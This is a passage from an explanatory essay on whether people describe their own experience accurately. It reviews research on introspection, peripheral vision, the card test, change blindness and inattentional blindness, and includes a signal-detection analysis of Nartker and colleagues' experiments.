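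Schwitzgebel thinks introspective errors can come from many sources, including expectations, popular theories and badly chosen tests. In one example he imagines, he feels discomfort in his cheeks while worrying about a deadline, and turns his mind away from the deadline to see whether the feeling fades. It doesn't, so he concludes that he must be anxious about something else as well, when the real cause is sinusitis. People can also slip into describing an object instead of their experience of it. The psychologist Edward Titchener, who trained observers to introspect at the start of the twentieth century, repeatedly warned them against this "stimulus error". When Schwitzgebel tried Titchener's exercises, he often set out to report his experience of a series of colours and caught himself naming the colours of the things in front of him instead.

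The stimulus error matters mainly in illusions, where a correct description of the object differs from a correct description of the experience. On Schwitzgebel's account, we should therefore expect introspective reports to have good accuracy for simple and familiar experiences and worse accuracy where expectation or theory has more influence.

The evidence for this account is fairly soft. Schwitzgebel relies mostly on plausible descriptions of his own mind, so he is using introspection to find out how introspection works. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argue that the brain does have a separate monitoring mechanism. In their interpretation, autistic people do badly on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs but can describe their own mental states, whereas people with schizophrenia can reason about minds but have trouble monitoring their own. Schwitzgebel sees no such clear pattern.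 He contrasts introspection with memory and vision, where well-established partial deficits suggest that some component processes are separable.

If Schwitzgebel is right, premise 2 wrongly treats introspection as a single process, but introspection still resembles perception. He thinks vision and memory also consist of many interacting processes, and he denies that introspection is simpler than perception or a better source of knowledge.

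### Mistakes that nobody corrects

People can check what they see in many ways. They can measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, feel along a stick that looks bent in water, or ask a friend to look. Over time they learn when not to trust their eyes. Someone who buys a jacket that looks navy under shop lights, then finds in daylight that it is black, may take the next one to the window before buying it.

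Introspection gets much less correction of this kind. No second sense gives a person another view of her experience, and nobody else can look at it for her. Van Leeuwen (2015), in *What makes you think you are conscious?*, quotes Graziano's claim that a brain can't discover its mistake by introspecting again, because introspection "always accesses the same incorrect information". Mistakes about experience also tend to have few practical consequences. A person who misjudges where a chair is may walk into it, but if she wrongly believes that she feels anger mainly in her chest, she may never have trouble because of it.

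Van Leeuwen offers phantom limb pain as evidence that even pain is open to correction, since therapies based on the brain's map of the body have had some success. But a therapy that relieves pain changes the experience without showing that the patient was wrong to say she was in pain beforehand.

Graziano probably overstates how closed introspection is. People can attend to an experience again and may change their minds about it, as Schwitzgebel expects observers of the cross to do. Researchers can also compare some reports with other evidence. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (Kane, Smeekens and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers interrupt people during a task and ask whether their thoughts have wandered. People make more errors, and their reaction times vary more, just before they report mind-wandering.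 This link holds even for errors that people haven't noticed, so they can't all be inferring their mind-wandering from their mistakes.

Some people do seem to infer that their minds were wandering, though. In one experiment, people reported more wandering after trials on which they had to hold back a response, where mistakes are easy to notice, than after ordinary trials. The type of trial could hardly have changed where their thoughts had been beforehand. The reports are informative but slightly biased, as one would expect if people combine several kinds of evidence about themselves. It is also easier to check where a person's thoughts are than what her experience is like. Reaction times can show that her mind was elsewhere, but not that her anger feels hot or heavy.

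A lack of correction allows errors to survive, but it doesn't show that there were many to begin with. Appealing to it is also slightly awkward for critics, because it relies on a difference between introspection and perception, whereas premise 2 asserts a likeness. If introspection were like perception, it would usually be right, because people usually see correctly where doors, cups and other people are. Churchland's comparison therefore implies that introspection lacks the infallibility Descartes is supposed to have claimed for it, but is still largely trustworthy.

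That credit isn't guaranteed either, because two processes of the same kind can differ greatly in accuracy. Sight, for example, is much more accurate than smell for finding keys. People know roughly how accurate their senses are because they have checked them often, but for most kinds of experience, nobody has a comparable record of checks on introspection. Premise 2 can support the claim that introspection is fallible, but neither critics nor defenders can use it to estimate how often introspection is wrong.

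### What people feel and why they feel it

Critics of introspection often cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In the study of shoppers and stockings mentioned earlier, the position of each pair on display affected which one people chose. The shoppers were apparently unaware of this, and some denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another study, people's ratings of a job applicant's flexibility depended heavily on whether they had read that she spilled coffee during her interview, but they didn't realise that the spill had influenced them. Their explanations of their own judgements closely matched the guesses of outside observers, so Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories about why people do things.

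These are mistakes about causes. A shopper who wrongly says that she chose the stockings for their knit may still be right that she prefers them. Nisbett and Wilson drew this distinction themselves in their 1977 paper. They wrote that a person knows what he is attending to and "what his current sensations are", and they allowed that people can know such things with near certainty. By their own account, then, their results don't count against a person's report that a line looks longer to her. Kane and colleagues complain that many sceptics forget this distinction.

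But Nisbett and Wilson didn't test whether people describe their sensations correctly. They exempted sensations, along with emotions and plans, from their own claim, and they supported this exemption partly by appealing to what almost all psychologists and philosophers would say. Their paper is therefore only weak evidence for or against the accuracy of people's reports of their sensations.

The Müller-Lyer figure shows that people can know how something looks without knowing why it looks that way. Almost anyone can say which line looks longer, but a viewer who says it looks longer because the fins draw her eyes outwards is offering one of several unproven theories.

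## How much people experience at the edge of vision

Critics who think people often misdescribe their current sensations find their best evidence in peripheral vision, which is everything a person sees outside the centre of her gaze. Scientists can measure how well people see there, and the measurements seem to conflict with how most people describe the experience.

### Sharp sight covers very little

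The fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision over only one or two degrees. Outside it, the cones (the light-sensitive cells that serve colour and fine detail) become much sparser, and the brain devotes far less of the primary visual cortex to each patch of the view. *Resolution limit of the eye* reports how much resolution fell between the centre of gaze and a point 10 degrees away, about the width of a fist at arm's length. It fell by a factor of 2.3 for patterns of light and dark, and by a factor of nearly five for red-green and yellow-violet patterns.

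Clutter makes peripheral vision worse. People can often read a single letter in their peripheral vision but fail when other letters are close to it. *Demystifying visual awareness* (Rosenholtz, 2020) explains that people may see the letters in the wrong order, or as a jumble of parts from several letters. Vision scientists call this crowding, and since most real scenes are cluttered, it probably affects peripheral vision most of the time.

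Yet people rarely notice any of this. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) point out in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* that someone reading a page doesn't find the surrounding text badly blurred, and someone looking out to sea doesn't see the waves die away towards the edges of her view. Eye movements can't fully explain this. A person making a sandwich looks almost entirely at the jar, the knife, the bread and her hands, and never directly at most of the kitchen. She also retains little detail from one glance to the next, perhaps three or four objects. And the room seems detailed to her almost at once, long before she could have looked at all of it.

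### The card test

Dennett devised a test that people can try at home. A person stares into her own eyes in a mirror, so that she will notice if her gaze strays. Without looking, she takes a card from a shuffled pack and holds it at arm's length, face towards her, just outside her field of view. Then she moves it slowly inwards, wiggling it. At first she sees the movement but can't tell whether the card is red or black. She can't name the card until it is almost straight in front of her. Schwitzgebel finds that people laugh in astonishment when a card is nearly at the centre of their vision and they still can't tell a jack from a queen.

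jacktlab, in *I lost my faith in introspection*, describes trying the test and at first being disappointed, because the card was obviously black well before it reached the centre. Then jacktlab glanced down and saw that it was red. On a second attempt the card seemed to be red, though less certainly, and it was black. What unsettled jacktlab most was that the whole visual field still seemed to be in full colour, even with a card at its edge that had no definite colour at all.

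jacktlab concluded that people can be deeply wrong about their own experience, and began to take illusionism more seriously. Frankish draws a similar lesson from a version of the test in which a helper holds up the objects. Schwitzgebel is more careful. People's surprise shows that they overestimate what they can identify out there, and a mistake about one's abilities is different from a mistake about one's experience. What people see in the ordinary way may also depend on what they saw a moment ago and what they know about their surroundings. The card test removes both kinds of help, since the eyes stay still and the card is unknown, so it might make the region of clear experience smaller than it usually is.

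The test also reveals less about colour than it seems to, because the marks on a playing card are small. According to *Deflating inflation*, colour vision is about as good in the periphery as in the centre once researchers enlarge the object to make up for the smaller share of cortex that handles the periphery. So someone who says that a red bus near the edge of her view looks red is probably right.

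### Looking in order to check

Schwitzgebel asks people how much of their visual field they experience as clear at any one moment. Most say that about a square foot of the desk in front of them is clear, with sharply defined shapes, colours and textures. He thinks they are wrong, and that they make the mistake because they normally check whether something is clear by moving their eyes to it. They look at the stapler and find it clear, do the same with the pen and the wood grain, and then conclude that all of these were clear at the same time.

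Dennett similarly thinks that people confuse detail they could get by looking with detail they already have. The mistake lasts a lifetime because people usually check for the detail by looking directly at it, and so they always find it.

But people can learn to attend to what they aren't looking directly at. Schwitzgebel suggests fixing the eyes on a distant point while thinking about how things look to either side of it, or letting the eyes wander over a book cover while thinking only about the parts they aren't on. Most of the people he has talked through these exercises eventually decide, to their surprise, that clarity drops off substantially within a few degrees of the centre. They describe a tiny clear area that darts about over a rather indistinct background, and they admit that their first answer was wrong.

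This evidence bears on introspection more directly than the card test does, because both answers people gave are about their experience. But it is informal, since it comes from Schwitzgebel's reports of conversations in which he coached people against an error he already believed they were making. He says he hopes he didn't browbeat them.

### Scenes without colour

In a controlled experiment reported in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets and let them explore films of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal or a dance performance in the street. The participants had no other task. Each of them watched four ordinary films and then a fifth that began in full colour. After seven seconds, the colour slowly drained from everything except a circle that followed the participant's gaze. For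 the last eight seconds, everything outside the circle was grey.

The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions, from whether anything had seemed strange to whether anything had been different about the colours. They tested four sizes of circle, with 40 people for each. When the circle had a radius of 10 degrees, covering less than 5% of the normal visual field, 30% of viewers failed to notice that colour was missing outside it. The share rose to 50% at 17.5 degrees, 65% at 25 degrees and 83% at 32.5 degrees. When the researchers showed the effect again and explained it, everyone who had missed the grey surroundings could see them and was astonished to have missed them.

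So their eyes could register the difference, and whether they noticed it depended on attention. In a second experiment, 20 people who already knew about the trick watched for disappearing colour. They did much better but still missed it about half the time when the grey began around 37.5 degrees from the centre.

Cohen and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the intuitive sense of a colourful visual world is largely incorrect. With the smallest circle, 70% of viewers noticed the loss of colour in the periphery, although nobody had warned them and the change was gradual. If peripheral colour normally contributed nothing to experience, nobody should have noticed that it was gone.

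What the others experienced is also unclear. Perhaps the scene looked grey to them and they failed to register it, or registered it and forgot. Cohen and colleagues think forgetting is unlikely, since the grey lasted for several seconds and the questions came straight afterwards, but they grant that their method can't exclude it. Or perhaps these viewers kept experiencing colour because their brains supplied it, in which case they were right about how the film looked to them, even though they were wrong about the film itself. Cohen and colleagues consider this possible but very hard to test, because a person can know that the tree behind her is green without experiencing any green.

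Even if the edge of the scene did look grey to participants, their answer was true when they said they hadn't noticed anything. They had overlooked something about their experience, which is ignorance rather than error. The introspective error would lie in the general belief people bring to the experiment, that their experience is colourful out to the edge of vision.

A small follow-up by Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, tested whether memory supplies the colour. Twelve people studied several scenes in virtual reality. Later, each person saw either part of a familiar scene or a plain grey image, then turned their head towards a neighbouring view that had colour only in the middle. Two of the six people who had just seen part of the scene noticed the missing colour, and none of the other six did. If memory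 supplied colour in the periphery, people with a fresh memory of the scene should have been *less* likely to notice that the colour was gone. Perhaps seeing part of the scene reminded them what to expect, which made the grey more noticeable.

### Overconfidence or extended detail

Beatson and colleagues review two explanations of why the whole visual field seems so detailed. The first is that people take in little from the periphery but overestimate how much they experience there, a bias researchers call inflation. If so, the report "I see it all in detail" is an introspective error. The second is that the visual system extends detail outwards from the centre and fills gaps using what it has learned about the world, so the periphery really does look detailed. In that case, the same report may be a true description of an experience that misrepresents the scene, much like the report that one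 Müller-Lyer line looks longer.

In 2018, Brian Odegaard and colleagues offered evidence for overconfidence. Participants judged which way a striped patch in their peripheral vision was tilted, then rated their confidence. The patch appeared either alone or crowded by two others. When participants got the tilt wrong, they were more confident in the crowded condition, where they had less information about the tilt. But both conditions were in the periphery, and the study would have needed a comparison with central vision to show that people overrate peripheral vision.

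Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021), in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, compared people's confidence in their central and peripheral vision. Their 15 participants judged the tilt of two striped patches in turn, one at the centre of gaze and one 30 degrees to the right, then chose which of their two answers was more likely to be correct. When people did equally well in both places, they tended to trust the central answer. They trusted both answers equally only when their peripheral performance was better by a margin comparable to the gap between 60% and 99% correct. A further experiment ruled out the possibility that they were basing their choice only on the size or contrast of the patches.

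This is the reverse of what inflation predicts, although the bias depends on the task. In a later experiment, people classified scenes as deserts, beaches, mountains or forests, seeing either only the middle of each picture or only its surroundings. Peripheral vision is good at this kind of judgement, and people were more confident in their peripheral answers even when they were equally accurate both ways. In other studies, people said yes more readily when asked whether something was present in the periphery, even when their sensitivity there was no worse. So people seem to have a laxer criterion for detecting things at the edge of vision, but they have no general tendency to overrate what they see there.

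None of these experiments asked people what their experience was like, which limits how much they can show. Toscani's participants judged whether their answers were right. A person might rightly distrust her judgement of a tilt and still be wrong about how sharp the stripes look. *Deflating inflation* questions whether confidence data bear on experience at all. Even the laxer criterion needn't involve an introspective error. *An embarrassment of richnesses* points out that researchers who believe in inflation usually suppose that someone who wrongly reports a patch of stripes has an illusory experience of stripes, in which case her report of her experience is correct.

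There is more direct evidence that the visual system extends detail outwards. In the uniformity illusion, a person stares at the middle of a display whose centre and surroundings differ, for example in the shape or colour of the elements. After several seconds, the surroundings often seem to change to match the centre. In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested whether this is just a failure to attend to the edges. They waited until people reported the illusion, then changed the centre to match the real surroundings, so the display really was uniform. Many people still saw the periphery in its earlier, illusory colour or size, which is hard to explain if they had merely stopped paying attention to it.

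More ordinary viewing produces smaller effects of the same kind. People judged a part of an object off to the side to be darker when they were looking at a dark part of the object than when they were looking at a bright part. The effect disappeared when they looked at something outside the object, which suggests that the visual system extends the brightness at the centre of gaze only as far as the object's edge. Knowing an object's usual colour seems to add colour too. To make a picture of a banana look grey, people have to tint it slightly blue, presumably because it otherwise looks faintly yellow. In an experiment with familiar objects, people needed a stronger correction when the object was 10 degrees from the centre of gaze.

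Beatson and colleagues did some of this work themselves, and they clearly favour extension as at least part of the explanation. One reason for caution is that the uniformity illusion usually takes several seconds of steady staring, far longer than the eyes normally rest on one spot, although a newer version works within a second. Also, when people who had experienced the illusion with tilted patches later judged a single patch, the aftereffect matched the real tilt of the patches they had been looking at, so at least some of the early visual processing had not changed.

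Both explanations may be correct for different parts of the visual field. Beatson and colleagues suggest that the visual system fills in peripheral objects that a person attends to, and that inflation may explain why the rest of the periphery doesn't look as poor as it should. *Defending subjective inflation* likewise treats the two as distinct but compatible, since people might give inflated ratings to detail that their brains have filled in.

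### Coarse vision need not look blurred

Rosenholtz takes a position between a richly detailed periphery and an almost empty one. She argues that people get too much from a quick glance for richness to be a mere illusion. They can tell almost immediately what kind of scene they are in, and roughly what a group of similar objects is like. She proposes that peripheral vision stores summary statistics. For each region of the view, it keeps information about which features are present and how they go together, but loses much of the detail about exactly where they are. The regions are larger further from the centre. A page of text in the periphery would therefore still look like rows of dark, letter-like marks, but the person couldn't read any of it.

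Rosenholtz uses the same idea to explain many failures to notice changes in a scene. The idea would also explain why people's impressions of the periphery are only partly right. Someone who says she sees a full bookshelf to her left is correct, but she is probably wrong if she thinks each title is distinct.

Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022) report results consistent with this in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*. They briefly showed people a ring of 24 coloured letters, each about 21 degrees from the centre of gaze, and told them to attend to one quarter of it. People correctly judged whether the colours in the other three quarters were varied or similar 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they rated their experience of those letters on a four-point scale, the average was close to the option saying that the letters vaguely seemed coloured in general but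 no individual colour was clear. In a second experiment, people's confidence was a good guide to whether they were right. Their reports of this limited colour vision were modest and fairly accurate.

Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, goes further and argues that peripheral vision can look as sharp and colourful as central vision. He built a computer model that reproduces the measured decline in human sensitivity away from the fovea, and ran it on 100 colourful photographs. The range and strength of the visible colours hardly changed with distance from the centre, and edge sharpness didn't decline.

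The seemingly paradoxical result about sharpness makes sense given how the visual system could detect blur. At every point in the visual field, it has detectors for coarse detail and for finer detail. On Haun's account, an edge looks blurred when the coarse detectors respond but the finest ones at that point don't. In the periphery, even the finest detectors are fairly coarse, so an ordinary edge makes all of them respond, and nothing indicates that any detail is missing. Haun quotes the vision scientist Stuart Anstis, who compares this to the way a kitchen table doesn't look blurred to people even though they can't see bacteria with the naked eye.

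If Haun is right, a person who says that nothing at the edge of her view looks blurred may be describing her experience correctly, even though she can't make out much there. However, his model shows what information is available to the visual system, and experience may not include all of it. The model also leaves out crowding and mostly represents what people can see when they attend to a place. Haun simulated a loss of attention and found only modest effects on colour and somewhat larger ones on sharpness. But he acknowledges that unattended parts of the view might differ from attended ones without anyone noticing, because people attend to a place whenever they check how it looks.

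### Three descriptions of the card

At one point in the card test, a person can see the card moving but can't tell its colour, although her whole visual field still seems to be in colour.

She may have no experience of colour where the card is and wrongly believe that she does. This would be an introspective error, but perhaps a small one. She says that the card itself doesn't look either red or black, and if this is so, she is right. Her mistake is the generalisation that her visual field is coloured *everywhere*, which she corrects when she attends to the card. Someone can similarly be right that a wall is covered in posters but overlook one bare patch. Hawkins's participants also reported a general sense of colour without definite colours for particular letters. jacktlab replies that if the impression of full colour is only a belief, people can't be sure which of their other apparent experiences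 are also only beliefs. But that worry is much weaker for a bright red object someone is looking straight at than for a general impression of everything around her.

Another possible description is that she experiences the card as red but misreports it, either by calling it black or by saying that she can't tell. jacktlab finds this barely intelligible and compares it to excruciating pain that the sufferer doesn't notice. Some theorists believe that people experience more than they can report or act on. Rosenholtz objects that it would be strange for the visual system to do so much work to produce an experience that can't be used for anything. jacktlab's first attempt has a simpler explanation, which is that the red card looked black. jacktlab was right about how the card looked but wrong about its actual color, so this was an ordinary perceptual error.

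It is also possible that the periphery is coloured until she tries to name the colour. Normally her visual system fills it in from what she knows and has recently seen. When she asks herself whether the card is red or black, she concentrates on a weak signal from an object she knows nothing about, and the colour disappears. Both of her reports would then be true when she made them. This would protect introspection, but if asking about an experience changes it, people know little about what their experience is like when they aren't asking. The explanation also fits poorly with the experiments, in which attending to the periphery made people better at seeing colour there, and it doesn't quite fit jacktlab's report, since the field as a whole still seemed coloured while jacktlab was trying to identify the card.

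The card test alone can't show which of these descriptions is right, because all of them predict that she will fail to name the colour. The results on summary statistics and colour diversity make the modest version of the first description more plausible than the alternatives. On that version, she experiences colour across much of her visual field, but none of it is definite enough for her to tell what colour the card is.

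### A false theory, or a failure of introspection

Defenders of introspection can reply that people's first answers come from a false theory. Many people assume that seeing is like having a complete picture in the head, so when someone asks how much of their view is clear, they describe that picture. Schwitzgebel's exercises make them attend to their experience instead, and then they answer correctly. Since they discover the error by introspecting, without any instrument to correct them, introspection can't be as bad as its critics claim.

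This argument has considerable merit. The people in Schwitzgebel's conversations gave up a lifelong belief after a few minutes of careful attention, and their new answer agrees better with the measurements of acuity. But when they gave their first answer, they were looking at a desk and sincerely trying to describe how it looked. If a theory can shape people's answers under those conditions without their noticing, it is part of how they normally judge their experience, and it makes those judgements less reliable. Coaching may help, but most reports of experience come from people who haven't been coached.

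Schwitzgebel also responds to the suspicion that he talked people into the second description. If their visual experience really is clear over a wide area, then they were right at first and went wrong when they introspected carefully. Either way, people who were reflecting calmly and in good faith got a basic feature of their experience wrong.

That argument assumes that the two answers conflict, as Schwitzgebel acknowledges. It also assumes that people's visual experience didn't change between them. Haun's analysis gives a reason to doubt that the answers conflict completely. "Clear" can mean that nothing looks blurred or that one can make out fine detail. Someone who first says that the whole desk looks clear, and later that only a tiny part of it does, may have switched from one meaning to the other and been right both times.

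This probably doesn't make everyone's answer correct. Schwitzgebel's question mentioned richness of detail, and people who answered that they experienced a square foot of sharply defined texture all at once were almost certainly wrong. But we don't know how many people make that mistake, because nobody in these conversations separated the two meanings. A researcher could separate them by asking people to keep their eyes on one word of a page, then asking whether the far margin looks blurred and, separately, whether they experience the individual letters there.

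## What people say they did not see

People can miss large objects close to where they are looking and afterwards sincerely deny having seen them. Either they did experience the objects and their denials omit or misdescribe part of that experience, or people experience much less than they usually suppose.

### A stranger with a map and a gorilla

In a 1998 experiment on the Cornell University campus, a man holding a map stopped pedestrians and asked them for directions. After 10 or 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them. Behind the door, a second man took the first one's place and continued the conversation. The two men differed in height by about five centimetres, wore different clothes and had clearly different voices. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed.

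Psychologists call this change blindness. A sudden change usually produces a flicker that attracts attention. If a door, a blank screen or an eye movement hides the flicker, people have to compare what they see now with what they remember to notice the change, and they often don't. When the two men repeated the experiment dressed as construction workers, one student who missed the switch said she had seen him only as a construction worker and hadn't taken in anything about him as an individual.

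Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice an unexpected object while attending to something else, and it doesn't depend on comparing two views. In the most famous demonstration, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, viewers watched two teams pass basketballs and counted the passes by the team in white. A person in a gorilla suit walked into the game, faced the camera, pounded their chest and walked off. According to the Illinois News Bureau, the gorilla was on screen for nearly nine seconds and half the viewers didn't see it.

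A pedestrian who missed the switch might have described each man correctly while talking to him, and only failed to compare the two. But a viewer who says "I didn't see a gorilla" is describing what she experienced a few seconds ago, and she could be wrong about it.

### Predicting what one would notice

Most people think they would do better than this. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) describes a study from 2000 in which Levin and other colleagues asked people about changes from earlier experiments. Participants predicted they would detect the changes 83% of the time, but only 11% of the people in those experiments had detected them. Predictions remained too high when participants imagined a gap of more than an hour between the two views. In a later study, some people said changes would "just pop out", and fewer than 15% mentioned memory when explaining their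 predictions.

These mistakes, like people's surprise at the card test, concern what people can do rather than how things look to them. Many psychologists blame the mistakes on a belief that sight works like a photograph. That belief may also lead people to overstate how much detail they see in their peripheral vision.

People don't always overrate their ability to notice changes. *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments* (Ortega, Montañes and colleagues, 2021) reports a study using a magic trick in which five playing cards secretly change. In the subtle version, the suits changed but not the colours. In the obvious version, a mixture of red and black cards became entirely red. People predicted that about 40% of viewers would notice the subtle change, but only 22.5% of a separate group did. They underestimated how many would notice the obvious change,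 predicting about 50% when 72.5% noticed it.

People doing such a task can judge themselves fairly well. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, participants were right about three-quarters of the time, and their confidence generally matched their performance. Loussouarn, Gabriel and Proust (2011), in *Exploring the informational sources of metaperception*, had 40 students search flickering pictures for a change and then estimate when it had first appeared. The students' estimates depended partly on how long they had been searching and partly on false feedback from the researchers about earlier trials. A photographic theory of sight can't explain those variations. The 83% figure mostly shows how badly people predict their performance in an unfamiliar task.

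### The car that changed colour

Frankish thinks change blindness is a problem for the view that people know their own experience with certainty. He imagines someone looking at a picture of a street on a screen. During a flicker, one of the cars changes from red to green, and she doesn't notice. The light reaching her eyes has changed, and so has the activity in the visual areas of her brain. Has her experience of the car changed too?

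If her experience has already changed, she can be wrong about it, because she hasn't realised that part of it is now green. If it stays red until she notices the new colour, the change in her experience comes too late to explain why she noticed. But believers in qualia usually say that people notice a colour *because of* how it looks to them.

Phenomenal realists, who hold that experiences really have phenomenal character, can accept that her experience turned green and reply that she is ignorant of the change but doesn't misjudge how the car looks now. If someone asked her what colour the car looked, she would look at it and correctly say green. If she insisted that it had looked the same all along, she would be wrong, but partly because of her memory. Even someone who believes introspection is infallible can allow this kind of ignorance. Frankish also describes his opponents as claiming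 certainty only for people who attend carefully, and this viewer wasn't attending to the car.

Memory also fails in a more extreme case that Frankish describes, in which a person's experiences of yellow and blue suddenly swap and she immediately forgets how yellow and blue things used to look. She wouldn't know that anything had happened, and he suggests that, for all anyone can tell, this happens constantly. She would be wrong about how things looked before, but she could still be right about which things look alike to her now.

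*An embarrassment of richnesses* defends a similar answer, arguing that failing to notice something doesn't entail failing to experience it. It distinguishes sensory properties, such as colour, shape and motion, from categorial ones, such as being a gorilla. Someone counting basketball passes may experience a black shape moving across the scene without experiencing it *as* a gorilla. The viewer of the street may experience red and then green without representing that anything has changed.

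This would also help with another of Frankish's examples. A woman looks for the pickles in the fridge, can't find them, looks away, and then sees the jar on the middle shelf. Frankish asks what her experience of that part of the shelf was like the first time. If it included the jar, it is hard to see how she missed it, and a blank space in its place would have stood out. A realist can say that she experienced a greenish, jar-sized thing among other jars and didn't recognise it. If so, she was right that she hadn't spotted the pickles, but she would have been wrong to say that nothing in her view looked like a jar.

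Alternatively, the car may never have looked definitely red or green to the viewer. If she hadn't attended to it, it may have looked like a coloured car of no particular colour, much as text at the edge of vision can look like text without any readable words. The picture could then change while her experience stayed roughly the same. Her mistake would be to think she had experienced a distinctly red car.

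A realist could even accept that the experience changes only when she notices the car, because "noticing" can mean either turning one's attention to the car or judging that it is green. Attention might help to produce the experience of green, which might then lead to the judgement. In that case the experience still explains what she says. But then unattended things would often look out of date or indefinite, which few people would say of their own experience.

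The viewer's memory is a less plausible explanation for why the old red lingers. As with colour in the periphery, the evidence is against it. Nautilus reports an experiment in which people could notice smaller changes in familiar images than in unfamiliar ones.

Frankish's dilemma is therefore a good argument against the idea that people know everything about their experience, including every change in it, but a much weaker one against realists who accept that people overlook things. The philosopher Rik Peels objects to any use of these experiments as evidence against introspection.

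### Asking about the thing people missed

In most studies of inattentional blindness, researchers have asked people whether they noticed anything unusual and taken "no" to mean that they were unaware of the unexpected object. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested that assumption in five experiments with more than 25,000 people (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025). Each person had only one critical trial, because an object is no longer unexpected once someone has asked about it.

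In Experiment 1, people saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a vertical red line appeared with the cross, near the left or right edge of the display. The researchers asked whether people had noticed anything unusual that wasn't there on previous trials, and 28.6% of the 374 people in the analysis said no. The researchers then told everyone about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

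In Experiment 2, the line was either red or blue, and people were asked its colour. Among those who denied noticing it, 58.5% answered correctly. But people strongly favoured one answer, and even among those shown no extra line, 78% guessed blue. The percentage correct can't separate this preference from real information about the line.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which Phillips used in the dispute about blindsight, was designed to make that separation. It treats the evidence available to a person as a quantity that varies randomly. The evidence is stronger on average when a stimulus is present, but a stimulus sometimes produces weak evidence, and noise alone sometimes produces strong evidence. In the simplest version, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for trials with a stimulus and one for trials without.

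Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is zero when a person can't tell presence from absence. Her criterion is the amount of evidence she needs before saying yes, and it is a point on the same scale. Its distance from the point halfway between the curves is called *c*, which is positive if she leans towards saying no and negative if she leans towards saying yes.

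Researchers can calculate both numbers from two proportions. The hit rate, *H*, is how often people say yes when the stimulus is present, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often they say yes when it is absent. The function *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first formula also works for a choice between two colours. "Blue" answers count as hits when the line is blue and as false alarms when it is red. A general preference for blue raises both rates, so it doesn't produce sensitivity.

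Nartker and colleagues used d′ to measure what the deniers could tell about the object. The last column below shows each d′ as the percentage of correct answers that people with no preference for either option would give.

| Experiment | Deniers' task | d′ | Equivalent % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Side of a line | 0.51 | 64 |
| 2 | Colour of a line | 0.38 | 58 |
| 3 (highly confident deniers) | Side of a line | 0.34 | 60 |
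| 4 | Colour of a moving shape | 0.82 | 66 |
| 4 | Which shape it was | 0.21 | 54 |
| 4 | Side of the display | 0.07 (not clearly above chance) | 52 |
| 5 | Colour of a moving shape | 0.12 | 52 |
| 5 | Which shape it was | 0.23 | 55 |
| 5 | Side of the display | 0.03 (not clearly above chance) | 51 |

Experiment 3 tested whether the earlier results came only from people who weren't sure of their denials. After answering the question about noticing, each person rated her confidence on a four-point scale. The 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still picked the correct side more often than chance. The 601 deniers who were one step less confident did only slightly better than chance, and the difference could easily be luck. One would expect the most confident deniers to have the least information, so the result for the small, highly confident group needs some caution.

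In Experiments 4 and 5, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the sides of a box while an unexpected circle or triangle crossed the display for five seconds. In Experiment 4, the shape was black or white, like the squares, and people were much more likely to notice it if it was the same colour as the squares they were following. Someone who missed it could reason that it was probably the other colour, which may have inflated the measure of sensitivity to colour. Experiment 5 therefore used orange and green shapes while everyone followed white squares. Sensitivity to colour fell sharply but stayed above chance.

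Experiment 5 is also the clearest example of the criterion at work. A quarter of the participants saw no extra shape, and 7.2% of them nevertheless said that they had noticed something. After a standard small correction, the false-alarm rate was 0.073. Among people who did see the display with the extra shape, the hit rate was 0.71. Since *z*(0.71) is about 0.55 and *z*(0.073) is about −1.45,

*c* = −½ (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

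and d′ is about 2.0. The halfway point between two curves that are 2.0 apart is 1.0 above the centre of the no-shape curve. People's criterion was at 1.45, so they required more evidence than a neutral person would before saying yes.

With the same sensitivity but a neutral criterion, about 16% of people shown the shape would have denied seeing it, rather than 29%. So on this simple model, reluctance to say yes accounts for a little under half of the denials. But false alarms would have risen from about 7% to 16%, so the reluctance also kept some people from reporting a shape that wasn't there.

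### What a denial might mean

Because each person had only one critical trial, Nartker and colleagues calculated these figures as if all the answers came from a single "super subject". The results describe groups and can't show how much any one person saw. For example, the 63.6% in Experiment 1 could arise if every denier had a little information about the line's side, or if 27% knew the side and the rest guessed, with half of the guesses right. The researchers prefer to think of awareness as a matter of degree, but the pooled figure alone can't show which explanation is correct.

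A wrong answer doesn't prove that someone saw nothing, either. She may have been aware of the line's orientation but not its colour, or pressed the wrong button. Some people in these studies presumably missed the object for reasons unrelated to attention, such as blinking or looking at their phones.

Sensitivity may also occur without awareness, because the brain might use information from the unexpected object to influence a guess without producing any experience of it, as many researchers believe happens in blindsight. Nartker and colleagues argue that when people make a deliberate judgement about an object's colour or shape, we should assume they consciously saw something unless there is good reason to think otherwise. They call this interpretation tentative and treat it as secondary to their finding about sensitivity. Phillips, one of Nartker's colleagues, makes the same kind of argument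 about blindsight.

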